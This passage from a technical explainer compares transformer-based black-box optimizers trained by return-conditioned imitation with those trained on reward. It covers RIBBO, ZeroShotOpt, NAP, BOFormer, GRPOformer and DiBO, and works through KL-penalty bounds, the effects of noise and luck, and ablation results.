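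Max.50 and Last.50 also remove the limit of 100p, because they can submit a proposal that the copy would make only after several more trials. The limit still applies to First.50, which submits one of 100 draws from the imitated policy. With a perfect copy of grid search, all 100 candidates are the next point on the grid, so First.50 has to submit that point. Last.50, with a five-trial rollout, would skip four points and submit the fifth, which the teacher would never propose at that stage.

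## What changes when the model is asked for a low-regret run?

Researchers can also use results during training by labeling each logged run with how well it went. They then train the model to predict the teacher's next choice from the history and the label. On a new task, the user supplies the label of a very good run, and the model proposes the choice a teacher would have made in such a run. Training still uses the behavior-cloning loss, and the program doesn't need to score candidates.

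The usual label is the regret-to-go, the sum of the regrets over the trials still to come. In the earlier example of three trials with regrets of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.20, the label is 0.70 before the first trial, 0.35 before the second and 0.20 before the third.

### How a request changes the policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyze this kind of training. With unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, the resulting policy follows from Bayes' rule:

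π(x | h, g) = π(x | h) × P(g | h, x) / P(g | h).

Here π(x | h) is the teachers' probability of proposing x after history h, and P(g | h) is the share of runs with that history that reached outcome g. P(g | h, x) is that share among the runs that continued with x. Asking for g therefore favors the inputs that most often preceded g.

Suppose two unlabeled teachers each supply half of the training runs. The first reaches low regret in 40% of its runs and the second in 10%, which makes 25% overall. A model that only imitates the runs follows each teacher half the time. If the user requests low regret, the first teacher's share rises to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 80%. The model also favors the choices that led each teacher to low regret. On a single task without measurement noise, all of the model's runs would then reach low regret, although only 40% of the better teacher's runs did so. The performance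 bound therefore does not hold for a model asked for low regret.

The behavioral bound still holds, but in a weaker form. Because P(g | h, x) can't exceed 1, a request can multiply the probability of a proposal by at most 1 / P(g | h), which is 100 if one run in a hundred reached the requested outcome. Choosing among 100 candidates by expected improvement (EI) can also multiply a proposal's probability by at most 100, but it can do so at every trial. On a single noise-free task, one request at the start applies the factor once to the whole run, so an event that occurs in one logged run in 10,000 can occur in at most one requested run in 100. The KL divergence between the requested runs and the logged ones is log(1 / P(g)), or 4.6 nats, compared with up to about 360 nats for 100 trials of EI selection.

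The total can be larger on noisy or unfamiliar tasks. If a trial gives a disappointing result and the user still demands low regret, that is in effect a new request with a new factor.

The limit no longer applies when no logged run had the requested outcome. P(g) is then zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and the proposals depend on how the network extrapolates from the labels in its training data.

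### RIBBO

Song, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization*, applied the idea to black-box optimization and called their model RIBBO. Five of its seven teachers also taught OptFormer: random search, shuffled grid search, hill climbing, regularized evolution and Eagle Strategy. The other two are CMA-ES and GP-EI, a Bayesian optimizer that combines a Gaussian process with EI. RIBBO's input doesn't include the teacher's name. After each trial, it includes the settings, the value and the regret-to-go

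R_t = (y* − y_{t+1}) + … + (y* − y_T),

where T is the length of the run and y* is the optimum. For the training runs, Song and colleagues used the best value observed on the task as y*. The loss is

−Σ log M(x_t | h_{t−1}, R_0, …, R_{t−1}),

where M is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's next input. Without the R terms, this would be ordinary behavior cloning.

A user could start with a desired total regret and subtract the regret of each trial. In the three-trial example, a user who starts with 0.50 would have 0.15 left after the first trial, 0 after the second and −0.20 after the third. Regret-to-go can't be negative if y* is the true optimum, so the model has no examples of negative values. When Song and colleagues started from zero, the model did well at first and then poorly as the labels became negative. Starting from 5 made the early trials worse but the final result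 better.

The solution, hindsight regret relabeling, keeps the newest label at zero and adds each trial's regret to all the earlier labels. After the three trials, the labels are 0.70, 0.35, 0.20 and 0, the same as in a completed run of three trials. Relabeling worked better than either alternative throughout the run.

Zero is still an extreme request because it means that every remaining trial will be optimal, which may happen when one trial remains but almost never when a hundred do. RIBBO therefore extrapolates for most of a run, and Bayes' rule puts no useful limit on its proposals. It continues to explore, however. On one test function, the standard deviation of its proposals fell from 0.37 at the first trial to 0.14 at the 60th and 0.01 at the 150th. Song and colleagues attribute the early exploration to the short history, which indicates limited knowledge of the task and so keeps the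 model cautious even with a label of zero.

Relabeling also requires knowing y* for the new task, which a user normally doesn't. If someone tuning a classifier sets y* 0.10 too high, the oldest label will be 5 too high after 50 trials.

### How RIBBO compares with its teachers

The main tests covered eight problems: five BBOB functions with 10 inputs, two HPO-B tuning problems and planning a rover's path, with 60 inputs. The tuning problems used two standard learning algorithms, a support vector machine (SVM) with three hyperparameters and XGBoost with 18. RIBBO matched or beat the best teacher on six of the eight, all except SVM tuning and rover planning. The best teacher varied by problem (GP-EI on Lunacek, Eagle Strategy on Rastrigin and CMA-ES on XGBoost), so a single method that performs about as well as all of them is useful even where it doesn't beat them.

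Song and colleagues suggest that SVM tuning is so easy that the added complexity of training and using RIBBO did more harm than good. On the rover problem, RIBBO came second to GP-EI. Because GP-EI is slow, the team had run it on only 50 training functions, compared with 300 for each of the other teachers, and it supplied 2.7% of the runs. A request can raise the share of such runs by a factor of up to 37, so the small share does not in principle prevent RIBBO from following GP-EI all the time. But 50 functions may be too few to learn GP-EI's policy from.

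The team also trained the same network without regret labels, once on all seven teachers and once without random search and shuffled grid search. Leaving out these two weak teachers generally helped, as one would expect when a network that copies its teachers gets their average score. RIBBO beat both versions on everything except SVM tuning.

Part of this advantage may arise because the network outputs a single bell-shaped distribution for each input. If one teacher would propose 0.2 and another 0.8, the best-fitting distribution is centered on 0.5, which neither would propose. A label that singles out one teacher avoids this blending, so it could help even if both teachers were equally good. OptFormer's token probabilities can represent two separate peaks, so a similar model trained without the label would have less of this problem.

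Another baseline was a simplified OptFormer that received the name of the teacher to copy. Song and colleagues told it to imitate Eagle Strategy, which did well on most of the problems. The simplified OptFormer performed much like Eagle Strategy, and RIBBO did better. This version had no text descriptions and didn't use value predictions to choose among candidates, so the result doesn't show that RIBBO would beat OptFormer (EI). A user who knew the best teacher for each problem could also have named that teacher rather than Eagle Strategy.

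Song and colleagues warn that RIBBO may perform worse if most of the runs it learns from come from weak teachers, even with the regret labels.

### Requests beyond the data

RIBBO had a forerunner, BONET, that learned from a single function. BONET, introduced in *Generative Pretraining for Black-box Optimization* (Mashkaria, Krishnamoorthy and Grover, 2023), starts from a table of past evaluations, with no logged runs. It creates artificial runs by sampling points from the table, favoring good ones, and sorting them from worst to best. It then labels these runs with regret-to-go and trains a transformer on them. To find new inputs, BONET gives the transformer part of such a run and a low regret label, and the transformer generates the rest without evaluating the function along the way.

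Mashkaria and colleagues sampled 5,000 points from Branin, a two-dimensional function with a maximum of −0.40, and removed the best tenth. The best remaining value was −6.12. BONET reached −1.79 on average with 128 evaluations. The team also requested total regrets well outside the range of the training runs, and the regrets of the generated runs followed the requests closely. So extrapolation can work, at least on a smooth function with two inputs.

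BONET also found better inputs than any in the data on seven design problems, including DNA sequences and robot shapes. This test was less demanding because every method had 256 evaluations on six of the problems and 128 on the seventh. On the shorter DNA task, the best score in the data was 0.44, and all eight methods compared reached at least 0.82. Like RIBBO, BONET needs an estimate of the optimum, though Mashkaria and colleagues found that it tolerated a fair range of errors in that estimate.

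Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) found extrapolation less reliable in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks on logs of a simulated walking robot, then requested increasingly high total rewards. With the poorest of three datasets, a simple network did best when the request was near the highest reward in the data, and its performance fell sharply beyond that. Decision Transformer, the method that inspired both BONET and RIBBO, remained stable. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it could ignore an implausible request because the request was a separate token. To test this, they merged the request with the rest of the input at each step. The modified transformer followed requests more closely, and its performance dropped when the requested reward exceeded those in the data.

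RIBBO merges its regret labels with the settings and values in the same way, which Song and colleagues found worked better than using separate tokens. Merging may also make the model more sensitive to impossible requests, and RIBBO's poor results with negative labels are consistent with this. A model that ignores extreme requests avoids this problem but can't benefit from them either.

The logs may not contain a good outcome even when one is possible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a noise-free problem in which the teacher has to make many correct choices in a row. The model favors the right first choice only when asked for a very high total reward, and the chance that a logged run earns that much is at most 10^(−H/2), where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is at most one run in 10 billion. Methods that learn the value of individual steps can combine good parts from different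 runs, but training on labels for whole runs can't do this in general.

### Asking for the winner among the teachers

ZeroShotOpt defines regret relative to the teachers, so a request for zero regret is always within the training data. For that data, Meindl and colleagues generated 1.6 million synthetic functions with 2 to 20 inputs and ran 12 Bayesian optimizers on each, one for every combination of six acquisition functions and two types of Gaussian process. Each of the resulting 19.2 million runs started with 10 random points and continued for 40 more trials. A transformer with 200 million parameters learned from these runs and from shortened copies of them.

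Each run has one label, which stays the same throughout. Since the task is to minimize, the label is

R = √[(b − b*) / (m − b*)],

where b is the lowest value in the run, b* is the lowest that any of the teachers reached, and m is the median of the initial random points. If m is 10, b* is 2 and b is 4, the label is √(2/8) = 0.5. The winner on each function has a label of zero, and zero is what the program requests on a new task.

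Without ties, one run in 12 is a winner, so the request can raise the probability of a whole run on a known training function by a factor of at most 12, which limits the KL divergence to log 12, or about 2.5 nats. The user doesn't need to know the optimum. The label depends only on the best value in the run, so it doesn't reflect how quickly the optimizer found that value.

Meindl and colleagues scored the model after 50 evaluations on new functions from its own synthetic family, on two standard synthetic suites it had not trained on (BBOB and VLSE), and on HPO-B. The uncertainties are standard deviations over five sets of random seeds.

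| Test set | ZeroShotOpt | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Own function family | 0.647 ± 0.011 | 0.629 ± 0.008 |
| BBOB and VLSE | 0.881 ± 0.003 | 0.878 ± 0.006 |
| HPO-B | 0.885 ± 0.009 | 0.915 ± 0.003 |
| HPO-B, after fine-tuning | 0.913 ± 0.002 | 0.915 ± 0.003 |

If the five sets are independent, the lead of 0.018 on the model's own function family is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The lead of 0.003 on the unseen suites is about one standard error, so it is a tie. On HPO-B, the original model was behind by about seven standard errors, and six of its 12 teachers scored higher. Fine-tuning on HPO-B runs closed almost all of the gap.

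No teacher was best on every test set. The best teacher on HPO-B, an entropy-based method, scored only 0.518 on the model's own function family. The most consistent teacher, a variant of EI that works with logarithms, averaged 0.802 over the three test sets, compared with 0.804 for ZeroShotOpt without fine-tuning. The model thus performs about as well as a good default teacher and is much faster. On functions with 20 inputs, it takes 5.6 seconds per evaluation, while that teacher takes 88 seconds.

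Even the clear lead on the model's own functions may not come from the regret label alone. The program also uses EI to choose among four candidates, and that step could beat the teachers without any label. It also samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which sharpens the policy much as a lower temperature does. Meindl and colleagues don't compare the full system with an otherwise identical one without the regret label.

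Researchers can also train only on the best runs instead of labeling all of them. Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *SemanticOpt* to train a 27-billion-parameter language model that reads descriptions of an experiment along with its results. On each task, they ran the Bayesian optimizer HEBO with three different surrogate models, picked the best performer after 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps, and used its runs for training. The model learned from more than 100,000 selected runs.

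The model is trained by ordinary imitation, but on runs already selected for good results. If the three surrogates win equally often, keeping only the winning run triples its probability, just as requesting the winner would. Filtering avoids extrapolation because the user never has to supply a label. However, the model learns nothing from the discarded runs, some of which might have shown how the function behaves in bad regions.

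Meindl and colleagues report that SemanticOpt beats HEBO on average when it receives relevant text. HEBO can't read that text, and SemanticOpt also uses EI to choose between two candidates, so this result doesn't show how much selecting runs contributed.

### Learning from random search

A stricter test would use a weak teacher, so that copying it couldn't produce a good score. Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, pretrained a model, JEPA-PS, on randomly chosen controllers for simulated machines, each paired with the total reward it earned. The model reads a sequence of these pairs and learns to predict an internal summary of the sequence after one more pair is added. When it proposes a new controller, it also receives a target reward, set at the 80th percentile of the rewards so far.

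On CartPole, where a controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart and the maximum score is 500, JEPA-PS averaged 366 over five runs. Random search, which produced the model's data, averaged 61. The cross-entropy method, a classical algorithm that repeatedly samples around its best points so far, scored 500 in all five runs.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from the requested reward. Setting the target to zero, to a random value or to the worst reward so far made no measurable difference to the CartPole score. Shuffling the rewards during pretraining, so that they no longer matched their controllers, also left performance unchanged. The rewards in the history did matter during the search, since replacing them with zeros lowered the score by 35%.

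Much of the search ability comes from outside the trained network. A fixed, untrained random projection turns the network's internal summary into a controller. The program then rescales the result using the average and spread of the controllers tried so far, and adds random noise. In tests on four altered versions of CartPole, an untrained network in the same program scored at least 490 in 14% of runs, compared with 47% for the pretrained one. With restarts whenever progress stalled, these shares rose to 66% and 84%. Pretraining clearly helped, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether asking for good results can make a model outperform a weak teacher.

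### Luck and skill

Some of the good results in the logs came from luck rather than good choices. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions that the teacher takes equally often. With illustrative numbers, the first always gives a reward of 0.9, while the second gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If the user requests a reward of 1, the model always picks the second action, because only that action ever gave 1, and its average reward is 0.1. In this example, requesting 0.9 would solve the problem.

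In another of their examples, no requested reward makes the model always choose the better action. One action pays 1 with probability 0.9, but the teacher takes it only 10% of the time. The other pays 1 with probability 0.1, and the teacher takes it 90% of the time, so the two actions produce equal numbers of successes in the logs. When asked for a reward of 1, the model chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. That is more than the teacher's average of 0.18 but less than the 0.9 it would earn by always taking the first action.

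Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average reward falls short of the requested total by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual result, α is the probability of the requested total in the data, and H is the number of steps. Without noise, ε is zero and the model gets what the user requested, provided that the outcome occurs in the data. With noise, the guarantee weakens quickly. For 100 steps, an ε of 0.001 and an α of 0.1, the limit is 120, although the total reward itself can't exceed 100.

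Tuning results are often noisy because training the same network twice can give different accuracies. Suppose setting A gives an average accuracy of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and setting B gives 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the model has one trial left and is asked for at least 0.85, it almost always picks B, which has a 4% chance of reaching that accuracy, while A has practically none.

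Summing over many trials reduces the influence of luck. Over 50 trials at the same setting, A averages at least 0.80 half the time, but B does so only about once in 5,000 runs. Requesting a modest average would therefore favor A, while requesting an extreme one, such as 0.85, would again favor B, although neither setting would realistically achieve it. RIBBO always requests zero regret, which is similarly extreme. If y* is the best value in noisy logs, it is probably a lucky measurement, which makes zero regret even less realistic.

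A label based on the best value in a run doesn't average out luck. Over 40 trials, the highest measured accuracy would typically be about 0.82 for A and 0.87 for B. ZeroShotOpt's labels would therefore rank B first if someone trained the model on such noisy logs.

Luck can mislead the model even without measurement noise, because the function being optimized is unknown. For example, a safe setting might always fall 0.1 short of the optimum, while a risky one is optimal on a fifth of tasks and falls 0.5 short on the rest. With one trial left, the safe setting has an average regret of 0.1 and the risky one 0.4. Asking for zero regret still leads the model to choose the risky setting, because the safe one never achieves it. The same request may be sensible over a longer run. With 20 trials left, trying the risky setting first and then keeping whichever is better gives an average total regret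 of 1.92, compared with 2.0 for always using the safe one.

The published results don't show how much measurement noise would hurt these models. The continuous HPO-B tasks used to test RIBBO return the same value each time an optimizer repeats a setting. ZeroShotOpt's synthetic training functions also have no measurement noise. A test on real training runs would need to re-evaluate the chosen settings with new random seeds, because the luck that misled the model would also inflate the best measured accuracy.

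## How do optimizers trained on reward differ from imitators?

Asking an imitator for a low-regret run lets results influence its proposals, but the model still learns only from choices that a teacher made. A reward-trained optimizer makes its own proposals during training, and the training adjusts its parameters to raise the score that those proposals obtain. For a policy π, the two objectives are

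imitation: maximize the average of log π(x | h) over the teacher's histories h and choices x

reward: maximize the average score of the runs that π itself produces.

The earlier teacher picks a low learning rate 70% of the time and a better, high one 30% of the time. A perfect imitator does the same, but the best policy under the reward objective always picks the high rate.

Training on reward and behavior cloning can use similar updates. A common way to train on reward is to let the model make a proposal, evaluate it, and move the parameters in the direction that raises log π(x | h), with the step multiplied by the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. Behavior cloning makes the same update on the teacher's proposals, but with a multiplier of 1. A cloned model therefore becomes more likely to repeat everything its teacher did, including the mistakes. In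 reward training, a result that is worse than expected has a negative advantage, so the update makes that proposal less likely.

An optimizer trained on reward has no teacher to bound its performance or behavior. But it has to discover good proposals by itself, and if training goes badly, it may perform worse than an existing algorithm that researchers could have copied.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving the teacher

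A compromise is to train on reward but subtract a penalty for moving away from the teacher. For a single choice, with reward r(x) and teacher policy π_T, the objective is

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π_T(x)).

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new policy from the teacher, and β sets the price of each nat. Because r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into

−β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / (π_T(x) exp(r(x)/β))].

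The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, but it becomes one after division by its total, Z = Σ π_T(x) exp(r(x)/β). With π* for the result, the objective is

β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore

π*(x) = π_T(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

It multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales them to sum to 1. If the high learning rate in the example earns a reward of 0.8 and the low one earns 0.5, then β = 1 raises the probability of the high rate from 30% to 37%. With β = 0.1 it rises to 90%, and with β = 0.01 the policy almost always picks the high rate. A very large β leaves the teacher's probabilities almost unchanged, while a β near zero is equivalent to training on reward alone, limited to options the teacher sometimes uses.

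Z is an average of exp(r/β), so it can't be smaller than exp(r_min/β). No proposal's probability can therefore grow by a factor of more than

exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, training can multiply a proposal's probability by at most exp(10), or about 22,000. A proposal that the teacher makes once in a million trials could then make up about 2% of the new policy's proposals. Halving β to 0.05 squares the limit, to about 485 million. Choosing the best of 100 candidates has a limit of 100, the same as training with a β of about 0.22. At any β, a proposal that the teacher never makes still has a probability of zero.

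The total divergence also has a limit of (r_max − r_min)/β, or 10 nats in the example. The best policy must score at least as high on the combined objective as the teacher, whose penalty is zero, so the policy's penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward. If the reward is a final score between 0 and 1 and the penalty sums the divergence over all trials, the 10 nats cover the whole run, which is far less than EI selection can build up. But if the reward is a sum over 100 trials, its range can be 100, and a β of 0.1 would permit 1,000 nats.

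The penalty is also lopsided. It averages over what the new policy does, so it can be large when the policy adds a habit the teacher lacks but is small when the policy drops one of the teacher's habits. For example, if a teacher picks settings A and B with equal probability, the penalty for a policy that always picks A is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The imitation loss averages over what the teacher does, so it would be infinite for a model that gave B a probability of zero.

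### Paying for the evaluations

Reward training requires a new evaluation for every proposal, and it requires many proposals. In *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes*, Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues (2023) trained a network for 2,000 rounds, each with 60 runs of 24 trials, for a total of 2.88 million evaluations. If each evaluation took two hours, as one ResNet-50 test does, they would take about 650 years on one machine.

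Researchers therefore train on functions that are easier to evaluate than the tasks they care about. One option is to draw functions at random from a Gaussian process, which is how the 2016 recurrent networks were trained. *Pre-training of Bayesian Optimization Algorithm through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses such functions to tune the parameters of an ordinary Bayesian optimizer, without a neural network or logged runs. For each parameter setting, the method runs the optimizer on N random functions and averages the summed regret. A second Bayesian optimizer uses this average as the setting's score and picks the next setting to try.

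Another option is to train on related tasks that take far fewer resources to evaluate than the target tasks. The survey *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a neural acquisition function that Volpp and colleagues trained this way. The network replaces a formula such as EI and scores candidates from a Gaussian process's predictions. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) uses the same idea and explains that the network is trained on reward because nobody can label a candidate with its correct acquisition value. An imitator doesn't have this problem, because its label is whatever the teacher chose.

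The raw score of a proposal is a poor training signal, since an accuracy of 0.78 may be excellent on one task and bad on another. Many methods therefore train a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect from the current position, and subtract its prediction from the actual reward. Maraval and colleagues' critic takes only the best value so far and the share of the budget already used as input.

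Instead of using a critic, group-relative methods have the model make several proposals from the same history and calculate each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. If the reward is accuracy and four proposals reach 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, the average is 0.76 and the advantages are −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. This avoids training a second network but requires four evaluations instead of one.

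A third approach learns Q-values, which estimate the total future reward if the optimizer tries a given candidate now. According to *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a method called FSAF uses a Q-value as the acquisition function. Unlike EI, a correct Q-value includes the value of a trial's result for later trials, so it addresses the weakness that the OptFormer planning experiments tried to fix with simulated runs.

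### Reward and prediction together

Maraval and colleagues' neural acquisition process (NAP) is a transformer that takes the history, the trial number and the budget as input and assigns an acquisition value to each of a finite set of candidates. The policy favors the candidates with the highest values. The reward at each trial is the best value found so far, so finding a good setting early raises the reward at every later trial.

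Training on this reward alone was unstable, and the network learned little. The team traces part of the problem to how rarely the reward carries news. A trial matters only if it sets a new best, and for a policy that picks at random the chance of this at trial t is 1/t. The expected number of new bests in a run of T trials is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T,

which grows only as fast as log T. It is about 3.8 for 24 trials and 5.2 for 100. Improvement doesn't help, because a perfect policy would find the optimum at once and never set another new best. Imitation gives a much denser signal, since each of the 100 trials in a teacher's run supplies a choice to predict.

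NAP's remedy is a second, supervised loss, which trains part of the network to predict the values of recorded trials from other recorded trials. The two losses have equal weight. Unlike OptFormer, NAP learns only the values from its records and learns from reward which trials to choose, so it doesn't matter which algorithm produced the recorded trials, or in what order. The network also ignores the order of its own past trials, because that order doesn't change what the results reveal about the function.

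On six search spaces from HPO-B, NAP and OptFormer (EI) beat all the other methods and were statistically indistinguishable from each other after 100 trials. NAP, which is trained on reward, has about 15 million parameters to OptFormer's 250 million. It was trained on about 80,000 recorded points rather than more than 3 million, and used 2% of OptFormer's computing time. But NAP needs a new model for each search space, whereas one OptFormer handles them all. Because of these differences, and because OptFormer is trained on imitation but has EI added in use, the test can't show which training objective is better.

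A comparison with another baseline, NP-EI, comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. NP-EI uses a similar network that learns only to predict values, and it chooses points with the ordinary EI formula. NAP beat it on HPO-B and also at tuning 135 settings of a solver for integer programs, designing antibody sequences, and choosing the steps of circuit design. Learning the acquisition function from reward seems to help beyond good value predictions. Chen and colleagues had found little difference between four acquisition functions in OptFormer, but all four were hand-designed.

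### Demonstrations without imitation

A reward-trained optimizer can also learn from an existing algorithm without copying it. *BOFormer* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer for tasks with several objectives at once, such as making a model both small and accurate. The usual measure of success is the hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area covered by the rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to each result. The transformer reads the whole history because the value of a new result depends on the earlier ones. If the earlier results are (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7), with (0, 0) as the reference point, a result of (0.6, 0.6) adds 0.06. If the only earlier result is (0.8, 0.7), it adds nothing, even though the best earlier value on each objective is the same in both cases.

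BOFormer learns Q-values on random functions from a Gaussian process. Random exploration rarely finds anything good, because a search has far fewer trials than there are candidates, so a hand-designed acquisition function called qNEHVI makes the choices in about 30 of the 3,000 training runs. BOFormer uses these runs, like all the others, to estimate how much reward each choice leads to, and isn't trained to copy the choices. A poor demonstration can therefore teach it what to avoid.

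In an ablation on three synthetic tasks, demonstrations from qNEHVI improved the results, while those from NSGA-II, an evolutionary method that is generally weaker on these tasks, made little difference. The quality of the demonstrations therefore matters even when the model doesn't imitate them.

BOFormer reached a higher hypervolume than its demonstrator, qNEHVI, on four of seven synthetic tasks and on all five tasks of tuning a 3D reconstruction method. The margins varied widely, with scores of 0.738 and 0.629 on one synthetic task and 0.9162 and 0.9159 on one tuning task. qNEHVI led on the other three synthetic tasks by at most 0.03.

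Hung and colleagues also trained a version of OptFormer on runs by hand-designed acquisition functions. It scored below both BOFormer and qNEHVI on all 12 tasks. This is weaker evidence for reward over imitation than it looks, because the OptFormer baseline had only 1,000 training runs and a window of 10, and the team notes that its training data didn't resemble the test tasks. Q-Transformer, which like BOFormer learned Q-values from reward, beat the OptFormer version on eight of the 12 tasks but lost to BOFormer on all of them, so two models trained on reward can differ by as much as a reward-trained model and an imitator. Hung and colleagues attribute the gap between Q-Transformer and BOFormer to their inputs, since BOFormer's history includes its own earlier Q-values.

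### GRPOformer's large lead

*GRPOformer* (Guo, Pan and Zhai, 2025) reports the most striking figures in favor of reward. The researchers tuned six types of machine-learning model on six datasets, for a total of 36 scenarios. The transformer proposes a group of settings, evaluates them all, adds the results to the history and updates itself using group-relative advantages. It learns from scratch, without a collection of logged runs.

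The scores use the same scale as OptFormer's, with 0 for a typical random setting and 1 for the best that any method found.

| Method | Mean score | Median score | Scenarios where it beat random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPOformer | 0.919 | 0.955 | 94% |
| SBOA | 0.868 | 0.898 | 92% |
| BOFormer | 0.577 | 0.644 | 89% |
| GRPOformer without the reward step | 0.526 | 0.514 | 83% |
| OptFormer | 0.436 | 0.588 | 78% |

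The gap between GRPOformer and OptFormer is very large, but it is hard to credit to reward training because the secretary bird optimization algorithm (SBOA), an untrained, hand-designed population method, comes within about 0.05 of GRPOformer and far ahead of both other transformers. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they trained or ran their OptFormer baseline, or whether it used EI to choose among proposals. They also tested BOFormer on single-objective problems, which it wasn't built for.

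Removing the reward step from GRPOformer lowers its mean score from 0.919 to 0.526. This shows that the design depends heavily on that step, but it doesn't compare reward training with imitation, because the reduced version doesn't imitate a teacher. It just feeds its own proposals back into the history for the next update. Guo and colleagues also don't give the group size or the number of trials. If a group has eight settings, each search step uses eight evaluations, and a fair comparison must count all of them.

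GRPOformer's mean rank is 1.81 among the five methods in the paper's main comparison and 1.31 among the three versions of GRPOformer in the ablation.

Guo and colleagues do use a KL penalty, but it compares the updated policy with the policy just before the update. The penalty is meant to keep training stable, and removing it lowers the mean score to 0.798. It doesn't keep the model near any teacher or, over many updates, near its own starting point. The formula for π* shows why. If each update multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), then k updates multiply the original ones by exp(kr/β). With a β of 1, each update can raise a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, but ten such updates have the same effect as one update with a β of 0.1, which can raise it by a factor of up to 22,000. The formula doesn't describe GRPOformer's penalty exactly, because that penalty measures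 the divergence in the other direction and only on the early part of each history. Still, a penalty whose reference moves with the policy can't set a lasting limit on how far the policy drifts.

### Examples first, then reward

Language-model developers often train a model on examples first and then on reward. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sequence to design problems. Its system, DiBO, starts from an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any position instead of writing from left to right. DiBO learns from 500 recorded designs per task, then proposes 128 new ones without feedback along the way.

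After a first stage that teaches the model the format, the supervised stage gives it seven designs with their scores and trains it to produce an eighth that scores higher than all of them. These examples come from a table of designs rather than from an optimizer's runs, so the model has no optimizer to imitate. The reward stage also uses recorded designs, but now the eighth may be worse than the others. The reward is the eighth design's score minus the best score among the seven, and training makes that design more likely when the reward is positive and less likely when it is negative.

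The ablation evaluates the stages separately. The scores are averages over eight random seeds, with standard deviations. The last two columns show results for an ordinary left-to-right language model of similar size that went through the same training.

| Task | DiBO, before reward | DiBO, after reward | Left-to-right, before reward | Left-to-right, after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.939 ± 0.031 | 0.946 ± 0.043 | 0.875 ± 0.008 | 0.915 ± 0.008 |
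| DNA, 10 letters | 0.704 ± 0.056 | 0.741 ± 0.027 | 0.633 ± 0.036 | 0.682 ± 0.053 |
| Ant robot | 0.929 ± 0.017 | 0.932 ± 0.022 | 0.894 ± 0.032 | 0.930 ± 0.000 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.908 ± 0.009 | 0.912 ± 0.017 | 0.905 ± 0.005 | 0.912 ± 0.011 |

For DiBO, the reward stage adds 0.013 on average, and on three of the four tasks the gain is well within the noise. The left-to-right model gains 0.033 on average, and its gain of 0.040 on the shorter DNA task is far larger than the variation between seeds. In these results, the reward stage seems to contribute little once the supervised model is already strong, although Sun and colleagues conclude that every stage is necessary.

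When trained on reward alone, without the two earlier stages, the model scored 0.437 on the shorter DNA task, no better than the best design in its data (0.439), and produced no valid designs on the ant task. One reason for these poor results is that this kind of reward training can only reweight outputs, and an untrained model gives useful outputs almost no probability.

Sun and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of DiBO. They explain that the recorded designs come from outside processes whose probabilities are unknown, so they treat the old policy as uniform. The model presumably stays near its supervised version because the reward stage has only 128 steps, against 1,024 for supervised training, and a much lower learning rate.

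A more direct test of the performance bound would be to train an OptFormer or BBO-Pile model further on reward, then compare it with the algorithms it learned to imitate. None of these papers does this, and Klein and colleagues still list training after imitation as future work in 2026. The closest case is from Lange and colleagues, who trained a model to imitate the evolution strategy SNES and then trained it further for better results. The further training made it much worse at tuning neural networks. It included no penalty for deviating from SNES, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a penalty would have preserved the model's broader ability.

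### When the training signal is wrong

A reward-trained optimizer learns what its training tasks reward, which may differ from what works on real tasks. This is a practical concern with surrogate benchmarks such as the continuous version of HPO-B, which score settings using a regression model's predictions. If those models tended to overestimate settings in the corners of the search space, where they have little data, an optimizer trained on their predictions would be rewarded for trying the corners and would waste trials there in real use. Tests on tasks from the same kind of regression model would hide the problem, because trying the corners would score well there too.

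An imitator is less directly exposed to the surrogates' errors because it would favor the corners only as often as its teacher did, although a teacher that ran on the same surrogates might have followed their errors too. For an optimizer trained on a KL-penalized objective, the formula for π* implies that overestimating a proposal's reward by 0.1 multiplies its odds against a correctly scored proposal by exp(0.1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 0.1 and 22,000 when β is 0.01.

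Researchers take precautions against such errors. Maraval and colleagues tested NAP and OptFormer on the recorded version of HPO-B because it contains only true measurements. When they needed extra training data, they sampled from a Gaussian process fitted to the records, but only near the recorded points. Sun and colleagues say one reason to avoid surrogates altogether is that an optimizer can move into regions where the surrogate's predictions are wrong. But none of these papers documents a reward-trained optimizer that learned to exploit a flaw in its training functions, so the danger for these systems is still only inferred.

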